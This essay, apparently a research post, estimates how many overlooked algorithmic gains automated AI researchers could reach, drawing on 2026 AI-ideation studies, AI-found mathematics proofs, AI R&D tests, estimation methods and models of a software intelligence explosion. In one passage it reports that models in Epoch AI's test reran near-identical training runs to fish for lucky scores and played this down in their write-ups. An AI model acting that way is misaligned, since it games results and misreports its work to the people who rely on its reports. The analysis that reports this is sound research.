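Discussion between agents has had small effects at best. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a simulated research community whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent. *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose five cheap experiments, alone or as a team, and the teams' experiments were not measurably better on average. There was also no evidence that the agents' favourite of their five was better than the first one they had written.

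Generating more ideas helps AI get closer to the ideas people have, at least for consumer products. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how far each of 200 human product ideas was from the nearest AI idea. Increasing the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000 cut the average distance by only an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478, though it was still falling. The distance for the human idea that was hardest to match fell even less, from 0.762 to 0.711. Generating more ideas therefore works slowly, and it works least well on the unusual ideas that would be most useful.

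Training has produced a larger change. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model to be original and sorted its proposals into seven kinds of research. Before training, the proposals were as varied as if spread evenly over about 5.2 of the seven kinds, and afterwards over 6.6, though greater variety doesn't mean the ideas were good. Part of the increase came from randomly swapping some of the model's actions early in training, so that it tried things it would otherwise have avoided.

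Rewarding a model for ideas that work may make it more cautious. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated system ran the experiments that a model proposed, and the researchers trained the model using the results as a reward. Its average idea improved but its best idea did not, because it settled on simple changes that reliably worked. We would expect this from biomedicine, where safe projects are also better rewarded on average. An evolutionary search, which fed earlier results back to the model without retraining it, did better. It cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. But the starting program was basic, so much of that gain may have come from methods that speedrun contestants already knew.

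A compromise is to keep an archive of the best idea of each kind, so that a mediocre but unusual idea isn't discarded whenever a conventional one scores higher. *Heuresis* (2026) compares six strategies for machine-learning research, two of which use archives. *IDEAgent* (2026) also searches for both quality and diversity, on the grounds that pursuing only quality produces near-copies and pursuing only diversity produces trivial or unsound ideas.

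### What AI found in mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several of the problems that people have studied hardest. Automated researchers that only repeated human habits should do worst on such problems.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

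These results are good evidence of overlooked ideas. If a single prompt makes progress on a problem, people had probably given it too little attention. A list of 4,000 open problems must include many that only a handful of specialists have tried, much like the human genes that nobody has studied. The results are weaker evidence of how hard the remaining 3,600 or so are.

Neglect can't explain why people hadn't proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed on his blog. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. In October,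 OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before, so people were still working in that field and making progress.

By the spring of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao and Andrej Karpathy had both remarked that AI was finding mainly the easy gains. That fit the evidence then. Many of AI's successes on Erdős's problems were solutions it had found in old papers, and Karpathy's own agent had made 20 small improvements to a training program. In mathematics, the description stopped being accurate after about half a year. An AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, and calling that problem easy in hindsight would mean only that an AI had managed to solve it.

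It is harder to say whether people overlooked these famous proofs, because they may have lacked the tools to find them. Alpöge's proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a proof needs anything like that much detail, it may have been beyond people, in which case the AI added a new ability rather than making up for human neglect. But a 76,000-line version appeared within five days, so most of the length was unnecessary. If mathematicians can trace the argument to methods they already had, the case that people overlooked it will be much stronger.

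People also chose these problems and, in Alpöge's case, guided the approach. Tang and Yang's agents were weakest at deciding what to work on with originality, which solving a well-known problem doesn't require. An AI that comes up with only a narrow range of questions can still be very good at solving problems people give it.

### What AI has found in AI research

Automated researchers have mostly made smaller discoveries in AI research. The best known are from AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Language models propose changes to the code, the system scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes.

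AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 mathematics problems, it matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. It also made an important kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of it.

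In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system beat the best human versions of another kernel, from the protein-folding program AlphaFold, by more than 15%. Cunningham and Shetty quote the expert engineers who set the task as saying that the system's strategy was like that of the best humans, "but executed better". People had found the right idea but had not fully exploited it. Automated researchers are well suited to finding such gains, and there may be a great many, but each is limited by how much the improved component matters to the whole system.

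Epoch AI ran a test that required something closer to invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to develop a new way of training a finished language model further. Their results were compared with SDPO, a recent human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

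On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but the figure falls to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Sol also seems to have based it on existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models played this down in their write-ups.

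The comparison sets a high bar because Epoch AI picked a human method that had already succeeded. Most human teams with the same budget would probably also fail to invent something as good as SDPO, but the test included no human teams, so it can't show how many would. A shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and did better, but still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, got several bad results and gave up.

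Models do much better at choosing experiments on a problem that somebody else has set. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

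Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

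To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 sort 540 final submissions from 18 models by how much each submission departed from the literature. Stronger runs more often combined or modified known methods, but no entirely new component appeared in any submission or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. With only about two dozen experts, we can't rule out that people invent something in one attempt out of ten. The models invented nothing in 540 submissions, which suggests a rate below about 0.6% if we treat the submissions as independent. People may be much more inventive than the models, but this test is too small to tell. The test is also short, whereas some speedrun contestants worked on the same program for a year, and METR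 classed about a third of the later records as inventions.

Much of the speedrun's progress came from borrowed and adapted ideas, so combining known methods well may achieve a large part of the reachable gains. But if further progress needs another change as large as the Transformer, these results give little reason to expect current models to find it in a few dozen hours of experiments.

### Why mathematics may not predict machine learning

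The same generation of models has produced historic proofs in mathematics but mostly modest gains in machine learning. The main reason is probably that checking whether an idea is right takes more resources in machine learning than in mathematics.

A computer can check a proof once it is written in Lean, and OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was in Lean a day after the models found it. But an idea for improving a language model has to be tested with a training run. Suppose an AI had 4,000 such ideas and 9% of them worked, the same share as in OpenAI's mathematics experiment. If each test used as much computing as Epoch AI gave each model, 3,000 hours at $2.50 an hour, testing them all would cost $30 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. If each idea needed a $10 million run to show its value, the total would be $40 billion.

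A training run can look successful by luck, whereas a proof that passes the checker is correct. If an automated researcher tests 1,000 ideas, ten of which help, and its test wrongly passes 5% of the others, it will have about 50 false discoveries mixed in with at most ten real ones. It will have to repeat the experiments to separate them. The agents in Epoch AI's test made this worse by searching for lucky results. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a milder form of the problem. The best human experts measured the random variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

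A theorem also stays true whatever anyone proves next, whereas an improvement to a small model may disappear in a larger one.

Researchers also have to decide what to measure. In mathematics, the problem statement defines what counts as a solution. To see how much models rely on such a target, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see the scores. Still, one would expect models to do worse without a known target, and developers who want a model that is better at research or conversation have no exact score to aim at.

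Some AI development is nearly as easy to check as mathematics. A kernel can be tested for correct output and speed, and a speedrun takes a minute or two. These are the areas where automated researchers have already beaten the best human work, so we should expect them to use up the overlooked ideas there first. But n-gram hints produced a sixfold gain, so we shouldn't assume that even these areas are nearly exhausted.

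More thinking could also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it read more widely, wrote down predictions and became 1.38 times as efficient, though the improvement was within the margin of error. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The best models closed about half of the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about 2030.

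A researcher who could predict results that well would run far fewer experiments, and machine learning would become more like mathematics. But these were all small experiments on one chip, and predicting their results may be much easier than predicting whether an idea will still work in a training run thousands of times as large.

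## Estimating how many gains remain within reach

Nobody can list the improvements that people have overlooked, but we can estimate their value indirectly from how long ideas go undiscovered, how often separate searches find the same ideas, or how many resources the next improvement takes. Each approach has its own errors. Calculations below without a named source are illustrations with rough inputs.

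### Multiplying the yearly gain by the delay

Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, describes a friend who keeps about 3,000 bottles of wine and drinks about 300 a year. On average, a bottle must therefore spend ten years in his cellar. The rule behind this is Little's law:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the number that arrive each year, and W is the average number of years an item stays. In research, an idea arrives when people first have the knowledge and tools to find it, and leaves when someone finds it. Because ideas differ so much in value, it makes more sense to count the orders of magnitude of improvement they offer than the ideas themselves. Then λ is the gain from ideas that become possible to find each year, and W is the average delay before an idea is found, weighted by the size of its gain.

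If new ideas add 0.25 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and the average delay is three years, the overlooked gains come to 0.75 OOM, a 5.6-fold improvement.

The yearly gain has some support. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new recipes and datasets gives 0.2 OOM a year. In the guessed breakdown of nanochat's saving over GPT-2, software accounts for a factor of 100 in about seven years, or almost 0.3 OOM a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain, or nearly 0.5 OOM, but some of that probably came from old scale-dependent innovations becoming more valuable as compute grew.

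The delay is much less certain. Five well-known late ideas in machine learning, from the rectified linear unit to diffusion models, were usable for an average of five to nine years before most people adopted them. But these ideas are famous because they were late, and Wolff points out that the three averages must all describe the same stream of items. We therefore can't combine the yearly gain from all ideas with the delay of the slowest ones. Many methods spread within months, so the three-year delay is a guess.

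An average delay can also hide big differences between ideas. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the law holds separately for each class of items and that the results add up. Suppose ideas that look promising contribute 0.15 OOM a year and wait one year, while ideas that look unpromising contribute 0.10 OOM a year and wait six. The overlooked gains are then 0.15 OOM and 0.60 OOM, which again total 0.75 OOM. The unpromising-looking ideas supply only 40% of yearly progress but 80% of the overlooked gains, so an automated researcher that tests only promising-looking ideas would miss most of those gains.

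Little's law doesn't require a steady flow or that items leave in a particular order, so it still works if people find the easy ideas first. But it gives the average stock over a past period, and Little calls it a tool for measuring, not forecasting. It also leaves out ideas that nobody ever finds, because they have no recorded delay.

These errors can be large. In the invented example of two fields that each began with 100 overlooked ideas, multiplying the number of ideas found per year by the recorded delay gives an estimate of about 16 ideas remaining in Field A, where discovery was slow, but the true number was 67. The same method gives about 31 for Field B, where people had nearly finished searching, but the true number was 12.

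### Comparing what separate searches find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching another batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish. The same reasoning works for ideas. If one search finds n₁ ideas, another finds n₂, and m ideas appear in both, the estimated total is

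N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two independent searches find 20 ideas each and share 10. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together the searches found 30 different ideas, so an estimated 10 remain unseen.

Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared such estimates with the actual number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

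One likely reason is that some defects are easier to spot than others, while the simple formula assumes all are equally easy. Ideas probably vary even more in how easy they are to find. Suppose there are 140 ideas, and each search has a 70% chance of finding each familiar idea and a 5% chance of finding each unfamiliar one.

| | Ideas that exist | Found by each search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
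| Familiar | 20 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 120 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 140 | 20 | about 10 |

The searches again find 20 ideas each and share 10, so the formula again gives an estimated total of 40. But 110 ideas remain unseen instead of 10.

Searches can also overlap because they rely on the same information. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in counting patients. The hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the ones who report the case to other registers, so the records overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimated total is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because dependence between sources can't be detected with only two. If searches overlap less than independent ones would, the estimate is too high. This would happen if a company gave each agent a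 different topic.

AI models trained on much the same text are far from independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that few gains remain. Almost every model in Prime Intellect's study found the same winning ideas, but the human record on the optimiser track was already 126 steps better than the best agent's result.

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) works within this limit when it applies the method to AI-generated ideas. It estimates how many ideas a particular technique can find, not how many exist. The method is therefore poor at measuring overlooked ideas but more useful for estimating reachable gains, which depend on the searcher.

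Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied a related method to 1,368 ideas from students, mostly for new products and businesses. If there are T equally likely ideas and people propose N, the expected number of different ones is

u = T(1 − e^(−N/T))

In one set, 271 of 290 ideas were distinct, which implies a total of about 2,100 distinct ideas (95% confidence interval roughly 1,300 to 3,300). Estimates for the five sets ranged from about 1,100 to 2,700. When Kornish and Ulrich allowed some ideas to be more likely than others, every estimate rose by 4% to 10%. That correction relies on how often the ideas in the sample were repeated, so it may miss a large group of very unlikely ideas.

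The result also depends on what counts as the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as identical if at least 70% of the people who compared them said so. Under a looser 50% rule, only 252 of the 290 ideas were distinct, and the formula gives a total of about 1,000, less than half the total under the 70% rule.

Even a perfect count of the missing ideas would not show how much they are worth. Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes that together gave 0.05 OOM. If a second, independent agent had also found 20 changes, 10 of them the same, the overlap would suggest that both had missed another 10, which might be worth another 6% in speed. But the n-gram hints that cut the speedrun record nearly sixfold were worth about 300 average changes from Karpathy's agent. If a few ideas are that large, a count of mostly small ones would not predict the total gain well.

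### Pricing the next improvement

The speedrun gives a more direct estimate. Each 1% cut in training time there costs an estimated $2,500 in human labour. A tenfold gain takes about 230 such cuts, so it would cost roughly $0.6 million if the price per cut stayed constant.

The price will probably rise at some point. Suppose it is multiplied by 2^β each time efficiency doubles. The cost of making the software A times as efficient is then approximately

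cost = $250,000 × (A^β − 1) / β

When β is zero, the price never changes and the cost is $250,000 × ln A.

| When efficiency doubles, the price of 1% | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same (β = 0) | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $1.7 million |
| rises by 41% (β = 0.5) | $1.1 million | $4.5 million | $15 million |
| doubles (β = 1) | $2.3 million | $25 million | $250 million |
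| quadruples (β = 2) | $12 million | $1.2 billion | $125 billion |

The first tenfold gain takes fairly little research effort in every row, but the effort needed for a 1,000-fold gain varies across rows by a factor of more than 70,000. In this model, r is 1/β in the long run, so r is 1 if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last, and 0.5 if it takes four times as much.

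The speedrun's β of about zero covers only one doubling of speed. METR also estimated that an invented change took roughly eight times as much work per 1% gain as a borrowed one. The average work needed per 1% gain should therefore rise as contributors run out of methods to borrow, even if inventing never gets harder.

What a gain costs when people do the research may not predict what it costs with agents. In their apple-picking model, Cunningham and Shetty assume that each dollar spent on people removes the same share of the remaining apples, while an agent's returns fall to zero once it has picked every apple it can reach. Under these assumptions, extrapolating from an agent's cheap early progress would greatly overestimate the gains it can still make.

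Improving a frontier model costs much more than improving one that trains in a minute or two. Suppose each 1% efficiency gain costs 1,000 times as much, or $2.5 million including experiments, and a company spends $1 billion. Efficiency would rise by 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) if the price of each 1% gain stayed constant, by 0.7 OOM if that price doubled each time efficiency doubled, and by 0.5 OOM if it quadrupled each time.

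The cost method can overestimate or underestimate the remaining gains. It can't locate a ceiling, because a constant cost per improvement implies that software could improve forever. It can also miss a low-cost idea that yields a large gain, such as the n-gram hints.

### Avoiding double discounts

Some ideas fail in large models, some add little when combined with others, and an automated researcher could not find others. Any estimate of reachable gains has to account for all of these losses, but each estimation method already accounts for some of them.

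| Method | Failure at scale | Overlap between gains | Limited reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | mostly included | included | needs a discount |
| Overlap | needs a discount | needs a discount | included if the searchers are agents |
| Cost, using speedrun prices | needs a discount | included | needs a discount |

The yearly gain in the delay method, for example, comes from whole recipes that developers used. It already leaves out most failures and measures what the ideas achieved together, so reducing it for overlap would count the same loss twice.

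There is no good measurement of how many ideas that help small models also help large ones. Karpathy reported that all of his agent's changes also helped a model twice as deep, which is encouraging, but a frontier model is vastly larger. Other ideas may help only large models, so small-scale tests would miss them. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one of five AI researchers gave the example of training from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

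Gundlach and colleagues measured overlap and found that the share of expected orders of magnitude that was kept ranged from less than a quarter to about two-thirds. Karpathy's changes seem to have added up well, but each was very small.

Suppose the possible algorithmic gains are 100 apples on a tree, and an AI agent can reach half of them. If people have already picked 60 apples evenly from all heights, about 20 of the remaining 40 are within the agent's reach.

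In tests, agents have recovered from less than 10% of known human gains on the main speedrun track to 82% on the optimiser track. Newer models would probably do better, so 25% to 75% seems reasonable for current models.

### A low, middle and high case

The delay method is the best starting point for a combined estimate because its yearly gain reflects whole recipes rather than one small contest. It still needs an allowance for ideas that people would never find. If dropped ideas stay unfound for 20 years as often as Clancy estimates, there are one to two unfound ideas for every found idea. Important ideas are much less likely to stay unfound, so the middle case assumes that the unfound ideas together are worth as much as the found ones before discounts.

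| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from new ideas | 0.2 OOM | 0.25 OOM | 0.5 OOM |
| Average delay | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| Gains people would find eventually | 0.2 OOM | 0.75 OOM | 2 OOMs |
| Gains people would never find | none | 0.75 OOM | 4 OOMs |
| Share of these that works at scale | – | 50% | 75% |
| Share of these left after overlap | – | two-thirds | two-thirds |
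| Overlooked gains after discounts | 0.2 OOM | 1 OOM | 4 OOMs |
| Share an automated researcher can reach | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Reachable gains** | **0.05 OOM** | **0.5 OOM** | **3 OOMs** |

In the middle case, the discounts for scale and overlap shrink the gains that people would never find from 0.75 to 0.25 orders of magnitude (OOM). Adding the 0.75 OOM that people would eventually find makes 1 OOM. The automated researcher can reach half of that, which is a roughly threefold gain in efficiency. The gain is 12% in the low case and 1,000-fold in the high case.

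The average delay affects the result most. In the middle case, increasing only the delay from one year to four raises reachable gains from 0.17 to 0.67 OOM, a factor of four. Varying the agent's reach changes the result by a factor of three, and varying the yearly gain changes it by a factor of 2.5.

The allowance for ideas that people would never find has a smaller effect across the table's range, but that range could easily be too narrow. Clancy also roughly estimates that at most 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. Taken literally, that would imply more than five unfound ideas for each one found and raise the middle case to about 1.1 OOMs. Clancy puts little weight on the figure, partly because inventors who discover an existing patent may stop work.

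The low and high cases set every input to its least and most favourable values, respectively. The inputs are unlikely to all fall at the same extreme by chance, but most of them are judgements, so the range is not a confidence interval.

The cost method offers a partial check. At the invented frontier price of $2.5 million per 1% improvement, the middle case would cost about $290 million if the price stayed constant, or $540 million if it doubled with each doubling of efficiency. A leading AI company could afford either. The high case would cost $1.7 billion at a constant price but $250 billion if the price doubled that way, so it is plausible only if the difficulty of finding improvements rises quite slowly.

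### Published judgements and the ceiling

No one seems to have published an estimate of this quantity, but a few experts have estimated something close. Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work. Elsewhere in the same paper they say around a month, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence. At the speedrun's 16 hours per 1%, a week to a month of work is an improvement of roughly 2.5% to 10%, slightly less than the low case. Agents have improved a good deal since March 2026.

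In March 2024, Forethought asked five researchers to consider a much stronger kind of automation, in which an AI company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. If software had been improving by 0.5 OOM a year and sped up by the same factor, it would gain 1 to 10 OOMs in a year. This conversion is loose because the guesses covered AI progress as a whole, with computing power still growing. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and considers their views most representative of people who expect fairly fast progress.

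One of the five expected diminishing returns once the easy advances were used up, unless computing power also grew. This view is consistent with the middle case and with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude (OOM). The high case is well above what it suggests. At the other extreme, Ryan Greenblatt's median estimate is 5 to 6 OOMs of algorithmic progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

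Greenblatt's figure, in orders of magnitude, is about ten times the middle case, but the two don't conflict. He includes everything that fully automated researchers could discover in a year, with each discovery building on the last. The middle case includes only ideas that someone could find with present knowledge, and assumes that the agents can find only half of them.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling is 9 to 19 OOMs above 2025 software. The middle case would cover about 3% to 6% of that distance, and the high case between a sixth and a third. The comparison is inexact because most measured rates of progress concern savings in compute, not greater capability. Still, the middle case would not change even if the ceiling were several OOMs closer, because it depends on how long ideas wait and which ones agents can find.

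## One-time gains or lasting acceleration

In the middle case, the ideas within automated researchers' reach add up to a roughly threefold gain in efficiency. Once the researchers have found them all, progress might return to its old pace, or the better software might make the researchers good enough to find the next threefold gain sooner. The two main models disagree about this because they assume different limits on an AI researcher. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, the AI is limited by the difficulty of the ideas it can find. In the growth model behind most forecasts, a fully automated researcher can find any idea a person can, and is limited by how much research it can do.

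### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty divide the undiscovered improvements into low apples, which people and agents can both reach, and high apples, which only people can reach. If q is the share of apples that are low, the share still on the tree is

q × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) × e^(−hx)

Here x is the money spent on people, y is the money spent on agents, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Only the first term, for the low apples, contains y.

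In an invented example, a tree has 100 apples, half of them low. For each million dollars spent on them, people pick about 10% of all remaining apples (h = 0.1), while agents pick about 63% of the remaining low ones (a = 1). The agents arrive after $5 million has been spent on people.

| Spending | Low apples left | High apples left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| $5 million on people | 30.3 | 30.3 | 60.7 |
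| Then $2.2 million on agents | 3.4 | 30.3 | 33.7 |
| Then another $2.2 million on agents | 0.4 | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| Or $2.2 million on people instead | 2.7 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

The agents pick 27 apples with their first $2.2 million. People would have needed $5.9 million to pick as many. With the next $2.2 million, the agents would pick only three more, while people would pick almost seven. The best time to switch back to people is when an extra dollar buys the same number of apples from either, which in this example is exactly after the first $2.2 million.

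People then continue to remove about 10% of the remaining apples per million dollars. The agents have permanently advanced the field without changing its rate of progress. A better model causes another jump. If it could reach 70% of the tree instead of 50%, and people had picked nothing in the meantime, it would have 12 more apples within reach.

The result also depends on whether agents or people pick first. Agents that start on the untouched tree always leave at least 50 apples, while people get below 50 after spending $7 million. Agents that start after people can leave far fewer than 50, because people have already picked some of the high apples.

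Real progress would be smoother than in the basic model, which leaves out several things. AI companies release models often, they use AI to make their human researchers faster, and one human discovery can open up many smaller improvements for agents to find.

### When the agents grow taller

If the apples are improvements to AI itself, each harvest can help the next generation of agents reach higher. In Cunningham and Shetty's dynamic model, every generation picks all the apples it can reach. The next generation's reach then rises in proportion to the total number picked so far, once there are enough to build a useful agent at all. They conclude that improvement sustains itself without more human work if

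f × b > 1

where f is the density of apples around the agents' current reach and b is how much reach each apple adds.

Suppose that each algorithmic improvement adds one point of capability, and a new generation of AI is 10 points more capable than the last. If those 10 points bring five more improvements within reach, the next generation gains five points, the one after gains 2.5, and the total gain, including the first 10 points, never exceeds 20. If they bring 12 within reach, the next three gains are 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points, and gains keep growing for as long as each added point brings as many new improvements within reach.

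This condition should count only the apples that people have left. The paper's equations imply this, although its stated condition omits it. Apples picked earlier have already contributed to the agents' current reach. If people have picked 60% of the apples at every height they can reach, only 4.8 of the 12 remain, and the process fades out. A neglected field could therefore support self-sustaining improvement when a well-searched field with the same number of ideas could not. Above people's reach, nobody has picked anything, so the full density counts again.

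Nobody has measured f or b for AI research, and Cunningham and Shetty present the dynamic model only as a proof of concept. They also give a version based on METR's time horizon, which would be easier to test. In that version, progress would become explosive if each doubling of the agents' time horizon improved their research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

### The growth model and r

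Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces the growth model with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up (r is above 1) only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

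Davidson and Houlden write the full model as

dS/dt = k × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments and k is a constant. The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to S. Davidson and Houlden hold C fixed.

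Their middle values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. When software doubles, so does the labour, which by itself would make the growth rate 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as high. Harder ideas divide the growth rate by 2^0.25 = 1.19. On balance, progress becomes about 3.5% faster. The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents:

r = αλ / β = 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2

An r above 1 therefore means acceleration, but at 1.2 the acceleration is slow.

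### How Davidson and Houlden get from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden reach the value of 1.2 by making five adjustments to an estimate from Epoch AI's data on computer vision. In that data, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, each time the number of researchers doubled.

| Adjustment | Effect | r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | – | 1.4 |
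| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to design algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation, which they place around 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The factor of 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put their final range at 0.4 to 3.6.

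The factor of 9/16 compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of capability, found that it doubled every 16 months. The ratio is similar for language models. By Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures, a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have had about half as many orders of magnitude of improvement since 2017 as one that kept up with the actual growth in compute. Using that ratio instead of 9/16 would put r at 1.5 after that step, rather than 1.7.

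The cut to r for experiments is the most doubtful adjustment. If α is 0.5, and labour and computing power for experiments have grown at the same rate, half of past progress came from the extra computing power. Holding that computing power fixed should halve r, from 4 to 2. The same later adjustments would lower r to about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden make a smaller cut because the most important experiments have grown with the models, so the extra computing power has not let companies run more of them.

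Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case where computing power supplies two-thirds of the research input. This cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. Chan and colleagues cite the same work for central estimates of the returns (r) between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, which the same cut would reduce to between 0.4 and 0.6.

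With r this close to 1, nobody can be confident whether progress would speed up or slow down. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback alone sustains an acceleration at about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for today's partly automated research to sustain an acceleration, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, though it has been rising.

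### Several doublings under a ceiling

To include a ceiling, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the limit. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

1. They assume that software recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes 11.4 days.
2. Put the ceiling 36 doublings away, about 11 orders of magnitude and the middle of their range. If r starts at 1.2, it falls by 0.033 with each doubling.
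3. Each doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, this factor is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. The next two take 10.7 and 10.4.

This treats a tenfold gain in training efficiency as a tenfold improvement in software. Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software slightly differently, as any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

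| Doublings completed | Total gain | r | Next doubling takes | Time since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1.2 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 6 | 64× | 1.0 | 10.0 days | 64 days |
| 12 | 4,100× | 0.8 | 11.3 days | 126 days |
| 18 | 260,000× | 0.6 | 19 days | 207 days |
| 24 | 17 million× | 0.4 | 62 days | 387 days |
| 30 | 1 billion× | 0.2 | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |

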